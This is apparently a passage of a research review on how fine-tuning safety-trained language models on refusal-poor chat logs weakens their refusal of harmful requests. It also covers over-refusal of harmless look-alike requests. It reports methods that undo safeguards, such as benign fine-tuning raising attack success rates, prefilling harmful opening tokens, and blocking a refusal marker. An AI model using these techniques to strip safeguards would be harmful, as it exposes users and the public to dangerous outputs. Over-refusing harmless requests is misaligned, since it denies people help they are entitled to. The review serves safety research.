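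A simple classifier trained to detect safety refusals from those internal states also classified refusals for lack of information correctly 80% to 86% of the time. A classifier trained on refusals for lack of information classified safety refusals correctly only 58% to 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing. If training carries over in the same way, the capability refusals in a user's log would help only a little in getting the assistant to refuse harmful requests. This is a guess, because Son and colleagues measured how models represent requests, and training on one kind of refusal may not affect the other in the same way.

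### Fewer requests, or fewer refusals of the same requests

The pushes describe the path that training takes. Where training would end if the model could fit the log perfectly depends on why refusals are rare. Below, "ideal" means ideal for predicting the log, and a model that is ideal in this sense may still be bad for people.

Let $r(x)$ be the share of the time that the logged assistant refuses request $x$, $q(x)$ the trained model's probability of refusing it, and $P(x)$ the share of the log that consists of that request. The average loss is

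$$\sum_x P(x)\,\bigl[-r(x)\ln q(x) - (1-r(x))\ln(1-q(x))\bigr]$$

For each request, the part in brackets is smallest when $q(x)=r(x)$, whatever the value of $P(x)$. Suppose a user goes from asking about picking locks in 5% of her messages to 0.5%. Refusals become ten times rarer, but the ideal response to a question about locks doesn't change. If she stops asking, $P(x)$ is zero and any value of $q(x)$ gives the same loss. This is the case with the recipe-and-spreadsheet log from the first section, which neither requires refusal to fall nor prevents it from falling.

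Deleting refusals is different, because it changes how the log answers the same requests. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the assistant refused a given request are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{refused})}{P(x \mid \text{answered})}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of refusals in the whole log. If somebody deletes refusals at random, the first fraction on the right stays the same and only $\pi$ changes, to $\pi'$. Statisticians call this a prior shift. The new ideal probability $p'$ follows from

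$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Cutting refusals from 5% of the log to 0.5% multiplies the odds of refusal by about 0.095. For a request with a 90% chance of refusal, the odds fall from 9 to 1 to 0.86 to 1, and the ideal probability drops to about 46%. Counting gives the same result. If the assistant got the request 100 times, refused 90 and answered 10, the deletion leaves between eight and nine refusals and the same ten answers. The ideal probability drops from 99% to about 90% for a request that was almost always refused, and from 50% to about 9% for one refused half the time.

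The factor is the same for every request, so each refusal logit falls by the same amount, about 2.35. The one-logit model therefore exactly describes the ideal response after random deletion, though it is a poor guide to the recipe log.

Deleting all the refusals lowers the ideal probability of refusal to zero for every request that the assistant ever answered. Kireyev's cartoon request, which GPT-4 Turbo refused nine times out of ten, would remain in the log with only its one answer. A request that the assistant always refused would disappear from the log, which would then place no constraint on how the new model responds to it. So deletion does the most direct harm on requests that the old assistant sometimes refused and sometimes answered.

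The formula doesn't cover a log from a more permissive assistant, since that assistant may be laxer about some topics than others. A model that fitted such a log perfectly would copy the assistant's refusal rate on each kind of request. For example, a stricter model that perfectly fitted the original GPT-4's replies in Kireyev's data would end up refusing only 11% of the messages with the highest moderation scores.

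### Forgetting

Neural networks lose skills that their training stops exercising, because training on new material changes weights that those skills relied on. A log without refusals doesn't exercise refusal, so on this account refusal can weaken even if no answer in the log specifically trains the model against it. Refusal should weaken gradually, and more with longer training, along with other skills that the log doesn't exercise.

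In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on either 100 or 5,000 harmless examples from Alpaca. They tracked the success rate of attacks on it and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%.

| Training | Attack success rate | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
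| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA adapter, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA adapter, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |

When Guo and colleagues trained all the weights, refusal collapsed within the first 100 examples and got no worse after that, while the exam score kept falling almost to the level of guessing. Forgetting is a good explanation for the fall in the exam score, but it explains the rapid loss of refusal only if refusal is much easier to forget than most other things.

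Training an adapter is closer to what a provider would do for a single user, and the adapter results look more like gradual forgetting. Refusal survived 100 examples but was much weaker after 5,000. The exam score fell by only about three points, so refusal weakened faster than general knowledge. A Qwen2.5 model of similar size reached only 9.1% with an adapter and 5,000 examples, so the size of the effect varies a lot between models. If the Llama pattern holds for chat logs, an adapter trained on a user's first month could pass a safety test that the same user's adapter fails after several years.

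### The first few tokens of a reply

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues from experiments on Llama 2 and Gemma models that safety training may change little more than how a reply begins. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%, since text that starts like a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore prevent most harmful answers by making such an opening likely.

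Qi and colleagues also ran the opposite test, starting the safety-trained model off with the first five tokens of a harmful answer. It then gave harmful answers 42% of the time, although it had refused nearly everything without them. In a token-by-token comparison, the base and safety-trained models differed most over the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much less after that.

If refusal depends on the opening of a reply, changing the opening is enough to undo it. Training on harmless answers could do this by accident. Llama 2's chat model assigns a very high probability to starting its reply to a harmless request with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" Many training sets go straight to the answer instead. Because the model assigns these direct openings a low probability, they produce large gradients at the first few positions, and Qi and colleagues suggest that the resulting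 large updates also change the openings the model uses for refusals.

The timing of the increase supports this theory. The chat model was trained on Samsum, a set of dialogue summaries, and separately on a set of database queries, each for more than 600 steps. With the summaries, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 25.5%, but it had already reached 22.1% after ten steps. With the queries, it ended at 14.9% and had reached 13.6% after ten steps.

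Making only the early training steps smaller prevented most of the damage. In related runs, ordinary training on the summaries gave an attack success rate of 23.4%, while training with a warm-up, in which the learning rate starts low and rises over the first ten steps, gave 3.8%. Both used the same answers the same number of times, with no refusals. When Qi and colleagues trained on 100 harmful answers, the rate was about 89% with or without warm-up. So harmless answers seem to weaken refusal in a different way from harmful ones, which conflict with it directly.

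But a warm-up shrinks the early steps at every position in the reply, so its effect doesn't prove that the first tokens are responsible. To test that more directly, Qi and colleagues changed the loss to keep the probabilities of the first five tokens close to the starting model's. Without a warm-up, this constraint worked on the database queries (2.0%) but did almost nothing on the summaries (23.1%). Their explanation of why harmless training weakens refusal is still, as they say, a hypothesis.

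If the first-tokens account is right, the style of the replies in a personal log matters. If the starting model wrote the replies, most of them begin as it would begin them now, so the gradients on the first tokens should be small. A log from a blunter assistant that skips the pleasantries should weaken refusal more, even if it answers the same requests.

This account also gives short refusals more weight than their share of tokens does. In the earlier example, 20 refusals out of 2,000 replies made up about 0.2% or less of the counted tokens. But every reply has one opening, so the same refusals make up 1% of the openings. If every token counts equally in the loss, the choice between "I" and "Sure" gets the same weight in a refusal as in a long essay.

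Training can extend refusal beyond the first few words of a reply. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama 2 chat model on answers that start out harmful and turn into refusals after a few words. When its reply began with five harmful tokens, the retrained model went on to give a harmful answer in 2.8% of cases instead of 42%, and training on the summaries raised the attack success rate only to 2.1%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard preference training, which teaches a model to favour one reply over another, with a version that proceeds in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply, the staged version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly. A model that starts with this kind of training should lose less of its refusal when trained on a harmless chat log.

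Extra safety training doesn't guarantee that a model will keep refusing after later training on harmless examples. Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on 256 additional safety examples, which brought its attack success rate to zero. Training it on 100 harmless Alpaca examples then raised the rate to 85.7%, higher than the 75.4% for the model without the extra safety training.

### The link between recognising harm and refusing

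Guo and colleagues argue that a model still detects harmful requests after it stops refusing them. In their account, models learn to represent harmful content during pretraining, and safety training then connects those representations to refusal. They think that harmless fine-tuning damages this connection, which they call "routing", in the last layers of the network but leaves the representations mostly intact.

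In one study, researchers converted Llama 3.1's internal state at each layer into scores for possible next words, just before the model produced the first token of its reply to a harmful request. They then compared the scores of typical refusal words with those of typical compliance words. In the safety-trained model, refusal words scored higher in the late layers. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal score still rose through the layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher.

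They then copied internal states from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one, a layer at a time. Copying the state of the final layer restored 96.9% of refusal's lead over compliance. A high figure is expected under almost any explanation, because hardly any computation follows the final layer and copying its state copies nearly the whole decision. Copying the states of earlier layers restored less, which is more informative because it places the change in the later part of the network.

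The ease with which refusal came back also supports Guo and colleagues' view. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to return the attack success rate to zero. That would be surprising if the model had to relearn what harm is, though less so if it had simply begun to refuse too much, which exam scores like MMLU wouldn't reveal. In a model that had received 10,000 extra safety examples, starting each reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without further training. But Qi and colleagues got the same kind of drop from base models that had never had safety training, so the drop can't show that safety training left something behind.

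Roh and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about audio models. They identified a direction in the internal states that separates refused requests from answered ones, and measured how far each model's states pointed along it. In a late layer of Audio Flamingo 3, this measure fell from about 186 to 34 after training on the selected quarter of the recordings, and to 8 after training on three-quarters, as harmful answers became more common. Training on the text transcripts, which hadn't raised the attack success rate, barely changed it.

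The paper concludes that the model still detects harmful content and has only stopped refusing it. It measures the collapse of the refusal signal but infers that detection survives, mainly because the audio encoder, which turns sound into input for the language model, was kept fixed during training. The language model itself was trained, however, and much of the judging of whether a request is harmful presumably happens there.

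A system prompt telling the models to refuse harmful requests brought the attack success rate on one test set below 1% in all three, which is better evidence that they could still detect harmful requests. A model must be able to tell which requests are harmful to follow that instruction selectively, although a model that reacted by refusing everything would also score below 1%. The measured direction is also weak evidence for Qwen2.5-Omni, because that model had complied with only one of the 520 harmful requests, leaving a single case on the "answered" side of the comparison.

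The two papers disagree about text models. Roh and colleagues think that fine-tuning a text model overwrites both detection and refusal, since the same weights handle both, and that audio models differ because their encoder stays fixed. Guo and colleagues found the refusal signal still present in text models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) gives some support to the idea that a text model can detect harmful content without refusing to write it. Its experiments insert the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful reply. The model's internal state at that marker distinguishes harmful from harmless content more and more clearly as the reply gets longer. Those models hadn't been trained on a refusal-free log, so it remains open how much of that recognition would survive such training.

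### Telling the accounts apart

| Account | Refusal should weaken most when | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | The log lacks many refusals that the starting model would have given | A large loss after training on requests that the model never refuses |
| Forgetting | Training runs long, and other unpractised skills decline too | A collapse within a few steps that spares those skills |
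| First tokens | The logged replies open differently from the model's own | An equal loss when the openings match |
| Damaged link | Training changes the late layers | Signs of recognising harm that disappear along with refusal |

More than one explanation in the table can be true. Guo and colleagues took their measurements at the first token of the reply, so damage in the last layers and damage to the reply's opening may be the same thing. Either could also lower a shared refusal logit, which would explain why training on maths problems made Heimann and Jacob's model less likely to refuse both harmful and harmless requests.

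One experiment would distinguish between several of these accounts. Researchers would have the starting model answer each request in a refusal-free log in its own words, then train one copy of the model on the original answers and another on the new ones. Neither set of answers contains refusals, so the class-imbalance argument predicts that refusal would weaken equally in both copies. The first-tokens account predicts much less weakening from the new answers. If refusal weakened equally in both copies, and weakened steadily further as the log grew, forgetting would be the better explanation.

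## Experiments that vary the number of refusals when a model is first taught to chat

The most direct test of whether the number of refusals matters is to train copies of one model on the same answers and vary only how many refusals are added. Researchers have mostly run this test on base models, which have not yet been trained to refuse. A hundred refusals can be enough to make such a model decline most plainly harmful requests, but it then also declines some harmless ones.

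### How many refusals it takes

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this experiment in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 examples from Alpaca. To make the safety examples, they took questions that hired workers had used to provoke a chatbot and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write safe replies, mostly refusals, and rephrase the questions as instructions. They trained LoRA adapters on three base models, LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B.

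Without any safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe replies to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. A judge model also rated how harmful the replies were on a scale from 0 to 4. The ratings began to fall with 100 safety examples (0.5% of the training set) and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000 (2.4% to 4.8%). Scores on general benchmarks barely changed, and the other two base models behaved similarly.

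Half a percent is no more than the share of refusals in many real chat logs. But nearly all of these examples refused plainly harmful requests, while in many logged refusals the assistant only says it lacks some ability.

An, Kim and Kim (2024) used much larger shares of refusals in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*. They took 1,000 ordinary examples and added 0, 100, 200 or 500 of the refusals that Bianchi and colleagues had collected. They repeated this with four base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Gemma 2) and three sources of ordinary examples (Alpaca and two smaller collections, Dolly and LIMA). The table averages the results over all 12 combinations.

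| Refusals added to 1,000 examples | Share of the training set | Harmful requests refused | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 25% | 7% |
| 100 | 9% | 78% | 15% |
| 200 | 17% | 82% | 18% |
| 500 | 33% | 85% | 19% |

(A look-alike is a harmless request worded like a harmful one, such as a question about how to kill weeds.)

The first 100 refusals raised the refusal rate for harmful requests by 53 percentage points, and the next 400 added only 7. The model was trained on each refusal ten times, in ten passes over the data. Single results are noisy. Mistral trained on Dolly refused 87% of harmful requests after 100 refusals, 67% after 200 and 87% after 500, so a difference of a few points is weak evidence that the number of refusals had an effect.

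When no refusals were added, the models still refused 13% to 41% of harmful requests, depending on the combination. They may have learned this from refusals in the web text they were first trained on, or from a few stray refusals among the ordinary examples. Some of the counted refusals may also have been confused replies, because the judge counted a reply as a refusal if it made no attempt to provide what the user asked for. The same may have happened with the base model in Kireyev's data.

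It's hard to tell from these two experiments whether the effect depends on the number of refusals or on their share of the data. A hundred refusals among 20,000 answers had a visible effect, and a hundred among 1,000 had a large one, but the experiments used different models, tests and numbers of training passes. To find out whether the effect of 20 refusals in a log of 2,000 replies depends on the count of 20 or the share of 1%, someone would have to keep the number of refusals fixed and vary the number of other answers.

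The theory in the previous section favours the number of refusals, or more exactly the range of requests they cover, because the ideal response to a request doesn't depend on how common the request is. The flattening in the table fits this, but it would also appear if the models were close to the highest score they could reach.

### Learning to refuse without seeing the requests

An and colleagues mainly wanted to know how much a base model already understands about instructions, not how to teach refusal. They therefore also trained each model on the replies alone, without the users' requests, a method they call response tuning. The training data for this method includes replies saying that the assistant can't provide instructions for committing a crime, but not the requests that prompted them.

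Models trained on chat logs with almost no refusals still learn to refuse. The average refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 29% with no added refusals to 46% with 100, 52% with 200 and 60% with 500. Gemma 2 9B, trained on Alpaca replies, went from 42% to 88%, while Mistral, trained on Dolly, only went from 18% to 39%. The added refusals stated the reason for declining, which the base models could apparently match to later requests, so they presumably taught the models more than a bare "I can't help with that" would have.

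Response tuning also gives a rough test of the idea that refusal behaves like one shared dial. In the earlier calculation, a change in only the overall share of refusals multiplied the odds of refusing by the same factor for every request. Deleting the requests comes close to that situation, since the data no longer pair any particular request with a refusal. Going from 0 to 500 refusals multiplied the odds by about 3.6 for harmful requests and about 2.2 for the harmless look-alikes. When the models did see the requests, the factors were about 17 and 3. (These come from averages over many models and prompts, so only the large difference is worth anything.)

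A model that sees each request together with its refusal mostly learns which requests to refuse, and to a lesser extent learns to refuse more in general. This helps when training on a personal log, where every refusal comes with the conversation that led to it. It also means that the number of refusals in a log is a poor guide to what a model will learn from it.

### Refusals that spread too far, or not far enough

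Bianchi and colleagues tested their models on 50 harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The model trained with 2,000 safety examples responded to more than half of them with needless caution. The results for harmless look-alikes in the table above show the same problem in a milder form. People write these tests to provoke this mistake, so an ordinary user would see it less often than the percentages suggest.

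Refusals unrelated to harm can also spread. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained the base model Llama 3 8B on Alpaca together with refusals of questions about time. These questions asked about events after the model's training data ended, or used phrases such as "this year" that the model couldn't interpret without knowing the date. Like many refusals in old chat logs, these are capability refusals. The researchers wrote about 2,000 of them and added 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% or all of them, or about 20 to 2,000 refusals in a dataset of roughly 52,000 answers. For comparison, they trained one model with no refusals.

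They then tested the model on three kinds of question: new questions about time, ordinary trivia, and a broad set of requests that a model should decline because they are incomplete, unanswerable, unsafe or beyond its abilities. Just 200 refusals, about 0.4% of the training set, made the model refuse more of the trivia and more of the broad set. With more refusals in the training set, the refusal rate rose from almost zero to about 15% on trivia and from about 40% to about 50% on the broad set.

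The 40% baseline also shows that a model can decline many requests after training on data with hardly any refusals. It is harder to tell what the ten-point rise means for safety, because harmful requests are only part of the broad set. The rise doesn't show that training a model to decline questions about next month will also make it decline to help with a weapon.

The spread stopped when Jain and colleagues added one contrast example for each refusal. A contrast example is a request that resembles the refused ones but gets an answer. Here, it was a question about a dated event between 1990 and 2020. With equal numbers of both, the model no longer refused more trivia or more of the broad set than the comparison model. (A provider shouldn't copy these particular examples. To avoid reproducing the news articles behind the questions, the researchers told the model that wrote the answers to make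 up details if necessary.)

In another experiment, the same group added about 10,000 refusals of many kinds to UltraChat, a set of roughly 200,000 chats. The model's refusal rate rose from 55% to 99% for unsafe requests, but it also rose from 1% to 32% for harmless requests close to the boundary. Adding about 1,000 contrast examples lowered the refusal rate for these harmless requests to 18%, while the rate for unsafe requests stayed at 99%.

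A log of recipes and spreadsheet formulas has thousands of answers but perhaps no contrast examples, because none of its requests resemble ones the assistant should refuse. A log that covers more delicate subjects may have many contrast examples, but they can be hard to tell from conflicting targets. Both are answers to requests that sound risky, and they differ in whether the assistant should have answered. If a provider deletes every answer to a risky-sounding request, it also deletes the examples that would have kept the model from refusing requests it should answer.

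Refusal training can also generalize too narrowly. Bianchi and colleagues trained models on the same safety examples phrased either as questions or as instructions. Models trained on questions such as "How do I break into a house?" complied with malicious instructions more often than those trained on instructions such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." An even mixture of the two worked about as well as instructions alone. The few refusals in one user's log may therefore protect mainly against requests phrased the way that user phrases them.

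The effect of adding refusals can also depend on the stage of training. Jain and colleagues added about 2,000 refusals to answer questions about time to supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, which raised the refusal rate for such questions from 12% to 67%. When they added the refusals to the later stage of preference training instead, the rate reached only 22%, even though the refusals made up a larger share of the data.

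### A marker for the decision to refuse

Jain and colleagues put a special marker, the refusal token, before every refusal in the training data and a different marker before every answer. After training, the model first produces one of the markers and then usually gives the matching kind of reply. In one test, the marker and the reply agreed about 95% of the time.

Whoever runs the model can change how often it refuses, without further training, by setting a threshold for the probability of the refusal marker. If the threshold is 0.5, the model gets the marker whenever the marker's probability is above 0.5. A lower threshold produces more refusals.

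The markers also made the model slightly better at distinguishing harmless requests from unsafe ones, even without any adjustment of the threshold. In the experiment with contrast examples, they cut refusals of harmless borderline requests from 18% to 13%, while refusals of unsafe requests stayed at 99%.

On a separate safety test, the researchers blocked the refusal marker. The model's refusal rate fell from 90.5% to 63.5% on unsafe requests and from 16.4% to 5.6% on safe ones. It therefore still refused most unsafe requests after starting its reply with the answer marker. This is some evidence against the strongest form of the first-tokens account, in which a reply that starts as an answer should usually continue as one. But the marker isn't an ordinary opening such as "Sure", and the model could still write "I'm sorry" straight after it.

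For a personal assistant, a marker might offer a way to make up for refusals missing from the log. In the earlier example of random deletion, the ideal odds of refusing shrank by a factor of about 0.095 for every request. If the marker's probability changed in the same way, a provider could get the old decisions back by lowering the threshold by the same factor in odds:

$$\frac{0.5}{1-0.5}\times 0.095 = 0.095, \qquad \frac{0.095}{1+0.095}\approx 0.087$$

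A threshold of about 0.09 would then have the same effect that 0.5 had before. Jain and colleagues didn't try lowering the threshold this way, and it would fail if training on the log weakened refusal much more for some requests than for others, because a single threshold can't correct for uneven changes. Still, it would be easy to test, since the provider could compare the marker's probability before and after training without judging any full replies.

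### The phrase and the explanation

A typical refusal has a stock phrase ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained four base models on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' collection. The responses in the safety examples contained only the phrase, only the explanation, or both. In a further version, each explanation named the specific act the user had asked about.

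| What the safety replies contained | Harmful requests the model complied with | Harmless look-alikes it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase only | 2% | 49% |
| Explanation only | 3% | 70% |
| Phrase and explanation | 2% | 47% |
| Explanation that names the act | 5% | 77% |

(The figures are averages over the four models and, for harmful requests, over two test sets.)

Training on either the phrase or the explanation alone was enough to teach the models to refuse. The phrase seems to cause much of the over-refusal, and leaving it out made the models only slightly less safe. Training on explanations alone also caused less over-refusal than either version with the phrase when Kim and Kim used up to 2,048 safety examples, and when they used models of 70 billion parameters or more.

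The explanations were about four times as long as the phrases, so length might have caused the difference. To check, Kim and Kim cut each explanation to its first sentence, which made it about as long as a phrase. Models trained on these shortened explanations still answered many more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones than models trained on phrases did. Replies that combined a phrase with an explanation were the longest and gave the worst result.

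Repetition of the phrase seems to do more damage than its meaning. Llama 3.1 8B answered 65% of the harmless look-alikes after training on the explanations alone, 40% when each explanation came with the refusal phrase, and 45% when each began with "Thank you for asking!" instead. The polite greeting therefore produced most of the drop that the refusal phrase did. Presumably the model learned that the greeting goes with sensitive requests and that caution follows it. The effect was much weaker in Qwen2.5 7B, where the greeting lowered the figure only from 71% to 65%.

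A model can also tie the phrase to a single word. In one run, Kim and Kim attached it only to the roughly 51 safety replies whose requests contained the word "steal". Llama then answered 52% of harmless questions containing that word, down from 64%. This is a concern for anyone who relies on the few refusals in a personal log. If a user's 20 refusals all start the same way and concern one subject, the assistant may learn little beyond refusing more requests that use that subject's vocabulary.

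The phrase also makes the start of a refusal more predictable. Kim and Kim measured the entropy of the first token, which is zero when the model is certain what to write and rises as its probability spreads over more options. For harmful requests, it was 0.04 in the Llama model trained on both parts and 1.11 in the one trained on explanations alone. Qi and colleagues had suggested that training on harmless data damages refusal by changing how replies begin. If so, a model that starts every refusal with the same few words might lose the ability to refuse more easily than one that can start in many ways. Kim and Kim didn't train their models any further, so this is a guess.

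These results do make it harder to count refusals in logs. When asked how to blow up a house, the model trained on explanations replied that doing so is illegal and dangerous, and suggested getting professional help with any problems at home. A search for "I cannot" would miss this refusal. Likewise, deleting every sentence that contains "I'm sorry" but keeping the rest of the reply may remove very little of what teaches the model to refuse.

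### Taking the refusals out

In 2023, people building open chat models removed the refusals from shared ChatGPT logs before training on them. Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison with a model trained on the same logs with the refusals left in.

An and colleagues' experiment can stand in for an experiment that deletes refusals if we read their table from bottom to top. On average, a model trained on 1,000 ordinary examples and 100 refusals refuses 78% of harmful requests, and removing the refusals and their requests before training lowers that to 25%. This corresponds to deleting whole exchanges from a log. It doesn't cover the worse case in which the log also contains harmful answers, since nobody put any into these training sets on purpose.

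There is also some evidence that models learn to refuse from refusals in ordinary conversations. Bianchi and colleagues point out that Vicuna, an open model trained on shared ChatGPT conversations, refuses to explain how to kill someone, although its builders hadn't set out to collect safety examples. They also found that Guanaco, a model trained on part of a public collection of assistant conversations called Open Assistant, gave unsafe replies to 24 of 50 malicious instructions, compared with 44 for LLaMA trained on Alpaca. This comparison is weak evidence because the two training sets differ in many ways besides their refusals.

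Models can also learn evasive replies from their training data. Another open model, MPT-7B-Chat, was trained partly on conversations in which the assistant dodged harmful questions by claiming not to understand them. It often did the same when Bianchi and colleagues gave it malicious instructions. Its replies were somewhat more harmful on average than those of LLaMA trained with 500 safety examples, scoring 1.65 against 1.22 on the scale from 0 to 4. A trainer who keeps every non-answer will therefore keep some bad examples along with the good ones.

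### Teaching refusal and preserving it

All of these experiments started with base models, which rarely refuse. They measure how many examples it takes to teach a model to refuse, but a provider needs to know how many it takes to keep a model refusing while it is trained on thousands of logged answers. There's no particular reason for the two numbers to be the same.

The one-logit model shows part of the difference. In it, training on a refusal raises the logit by $1-p$, where $p$ is the current chance of refusing. The increase is 0.75 at $p=0.25$, the average for models trained without refusals in An and colleagues' experiment, but only 0.01 in a safety-trained model with $p=0.99$. The same example therefore raises the logit 75 times as much in the first model, and it has almost no effect on the safety-trained model until that model has started to refuse less often.

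A safety-trained model might therefore need fewer refusals, because it only has to keep its existing ability to refuse. Guo and colleagues needed ten safety examples to restore refusal in a model that had lost it. But a safety-trained model might need more refusals if the log contains answers that conflict with refusing, which the answers in Alpaca and similar collections mostly don't. Only experiments that add refusals while tuning a safety-trained model can settle this.

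The answer may also differ between starting models, because some released chat models refuse much less than others. Kim and Kim found that the official chat version of Mistral 7B complied with about 70% of the harmful requests in a benchmark. When they instead trained the Mistral base model on their 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 refusals, it complied with almost none. If an assistant starts from a model like the official chat version, adding a few hundred refusals to the user's log could make it safer than it was before personal training.

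## Experiments that fine-tune safety-trained models on harmless answers

A provider that adapts an assistant to its user starts with a model that already refuses harmful requests and trains it on mostly harmless answers. Several groups have tested this with public datasets instead of a chat log. Their results range from almost no change to the loss of most refusals, and the training and testing methods seem to matter about as much as the data.

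### The first measurements

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on ordinary instructions and answers from Alpaca and Dolly, with one pass over each dataset. They also trained the Llama model on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of questions and answers about images. They gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 from each of 11 categories that OpenAI's or Meta's rules prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate the replies from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of replies rated 5, the worst score.

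| Model | Training set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

(The "before" figures differ within a model because each dataset came with its own system prompt, which the researchers also used in the tests.)

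The models mostly either still refused a request or answered it fully. After training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a mean rating of 2.47. Since 31.8% of its replies scored 5, the rest must have averaged about 1.3, which is close to a clear refusal. The loss of safety was consistently larger for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories, so an average over all requests can hide a large loss in one category.

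Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained all of Llama's weights with the officially recommended settings, a learning rate of 0.00002 and batches of 128 examples (the model takes one training step per batch). In further runs on Alpaca, they raised the learning rate to 0.00005 and cut the batch size to 64, 32 or 16. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the model more harmful, possibly because the updates were larger and less stable. Smaller batches also mean more updates per pass over the data, eight times as many with batches of 16 as with batches of 128. More passes didn't reliably make the model more harmful. The researchers suspect that an overfitted model gets worse at answering all requests, including harmful ones.

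Smaller batches did more damage in these runs, and a provider would probably use them for personal logs because the logs are small. With 2,000 replies and batches of 128, one pass takes only 16 steps.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues also found that mixing refusals into the training data reduced the damage but did not remove it. Both models they tested are now old, and newer ones might be damaged less.

### Two results from 2026

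Results for newer models differ on how much this fine-tuning weakens refusal. In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 1,000 ordinary examples as a control for a different method. The examples came from Alpaca-GPT4, a version of Alpaca with answers by GPT-4.

The models then received three sets of harmful requests. AdvBench has about 500 instructions to do something dangerous or illegal, HEx-PHI is the set of 330 requests from the 2023 experiments, and Sorry-Bench has 440 requests in 44 narrow categories. The table shows the percentage of replies that a judge model classified as safe, before and after training.

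| Model | AdvBench | HEx-PHI | Sorry-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 → 96.5 | 99.4 → 92.7 | 81.4 → 66.8 |
| Qwen2 7B | 99.2 → 74.8 | 90.3 → 67.6 | 53.6 → 35.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.4 → 88.5 | 92.1 → 79.4 | 78.9 → 34.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99.8 → 78.9 | 100 → 77.0 | 86.8 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100 → 76.5 | 95.5 → 67.9 | 64.1 → 38.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 → 67.3 | 92.1 → 61.8 | 92.7 → 38.0 |

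Every model became less safe on every test. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell by only six points on AdvBench, but the number of safe replies it gave on Sorry-Bench fell by more than half.

*Safety Offset Learning* includes a similar control with a much milder result. After training on 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca, Llama 3.1 8B had a mean harmfulness score of 1.13 on AdvBench, 1.36 on Sorry-Bench and 1.69 on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. The paper describes this as close to the model's starting behaviour. Llama 3.2 3B scored between 1.04 and 1.68 on the same three tests, and Qwen3 4B between 1.00 and 1.12. In a smaller run on 100 harmless examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.01 on AdvBench before training and 1.00 after.

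### How far the two results conflict

On AdvBench, the two results for Llama 3.1 8B are compatible. Guo, Xu and colleagues' judge classified 11.5% of the model's replies as unsafe after training. If each of those replies scored 2 for harmfulness and the others scored 1, the mean would be about 1.12, and if each scored 5, it would be 1.46. The other paper's mean of 1.13 is at the low end of that range.

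The two groups' results also differed before fine-tuning. The judge rated 5.6% of the model's AdvBench replies unsafe, while *Safety Offset Learning* reports that only 1% lacked a refusal phrase. So part of the gap must come from the judges, the prompts or other details of the tests.

The Sorry-Bench results are harder to reconcile. The judge counted 65% of the trained model's replies as unsafe. If each of those replies had a harmfulness score of at least 2, the mean would be at least 1.65, but the other group measured a mean of 1.36. The paper gives no Sorry-Bench score for the untrained model, so it doesn't show how much of the 1.36 was there before training.

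The choice of judge could explain some of this. Sorry-Bench's own judge classifies each reply as fulfilling or refusing the request. A reply that goes along with the request but contains nothing dangerous counts as a failure, whereas a judge of harm may give it a 1 or a 2. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) applied the Sorry-Bench judge and a classifier of harmful content to replies from models they had trained on Alpaca. The judge generally labelled more replies as compliant than the classifier labelled as harmful. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, harm often fell between the first and fifth pass over the data while compliance rose.

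But the judge's strictness alone can't explain a 44-point drop, because the same judge scored the model before and after training. The model must have become much more likely to comply with Sorry-Bench requests, even if many of its answers were mild.

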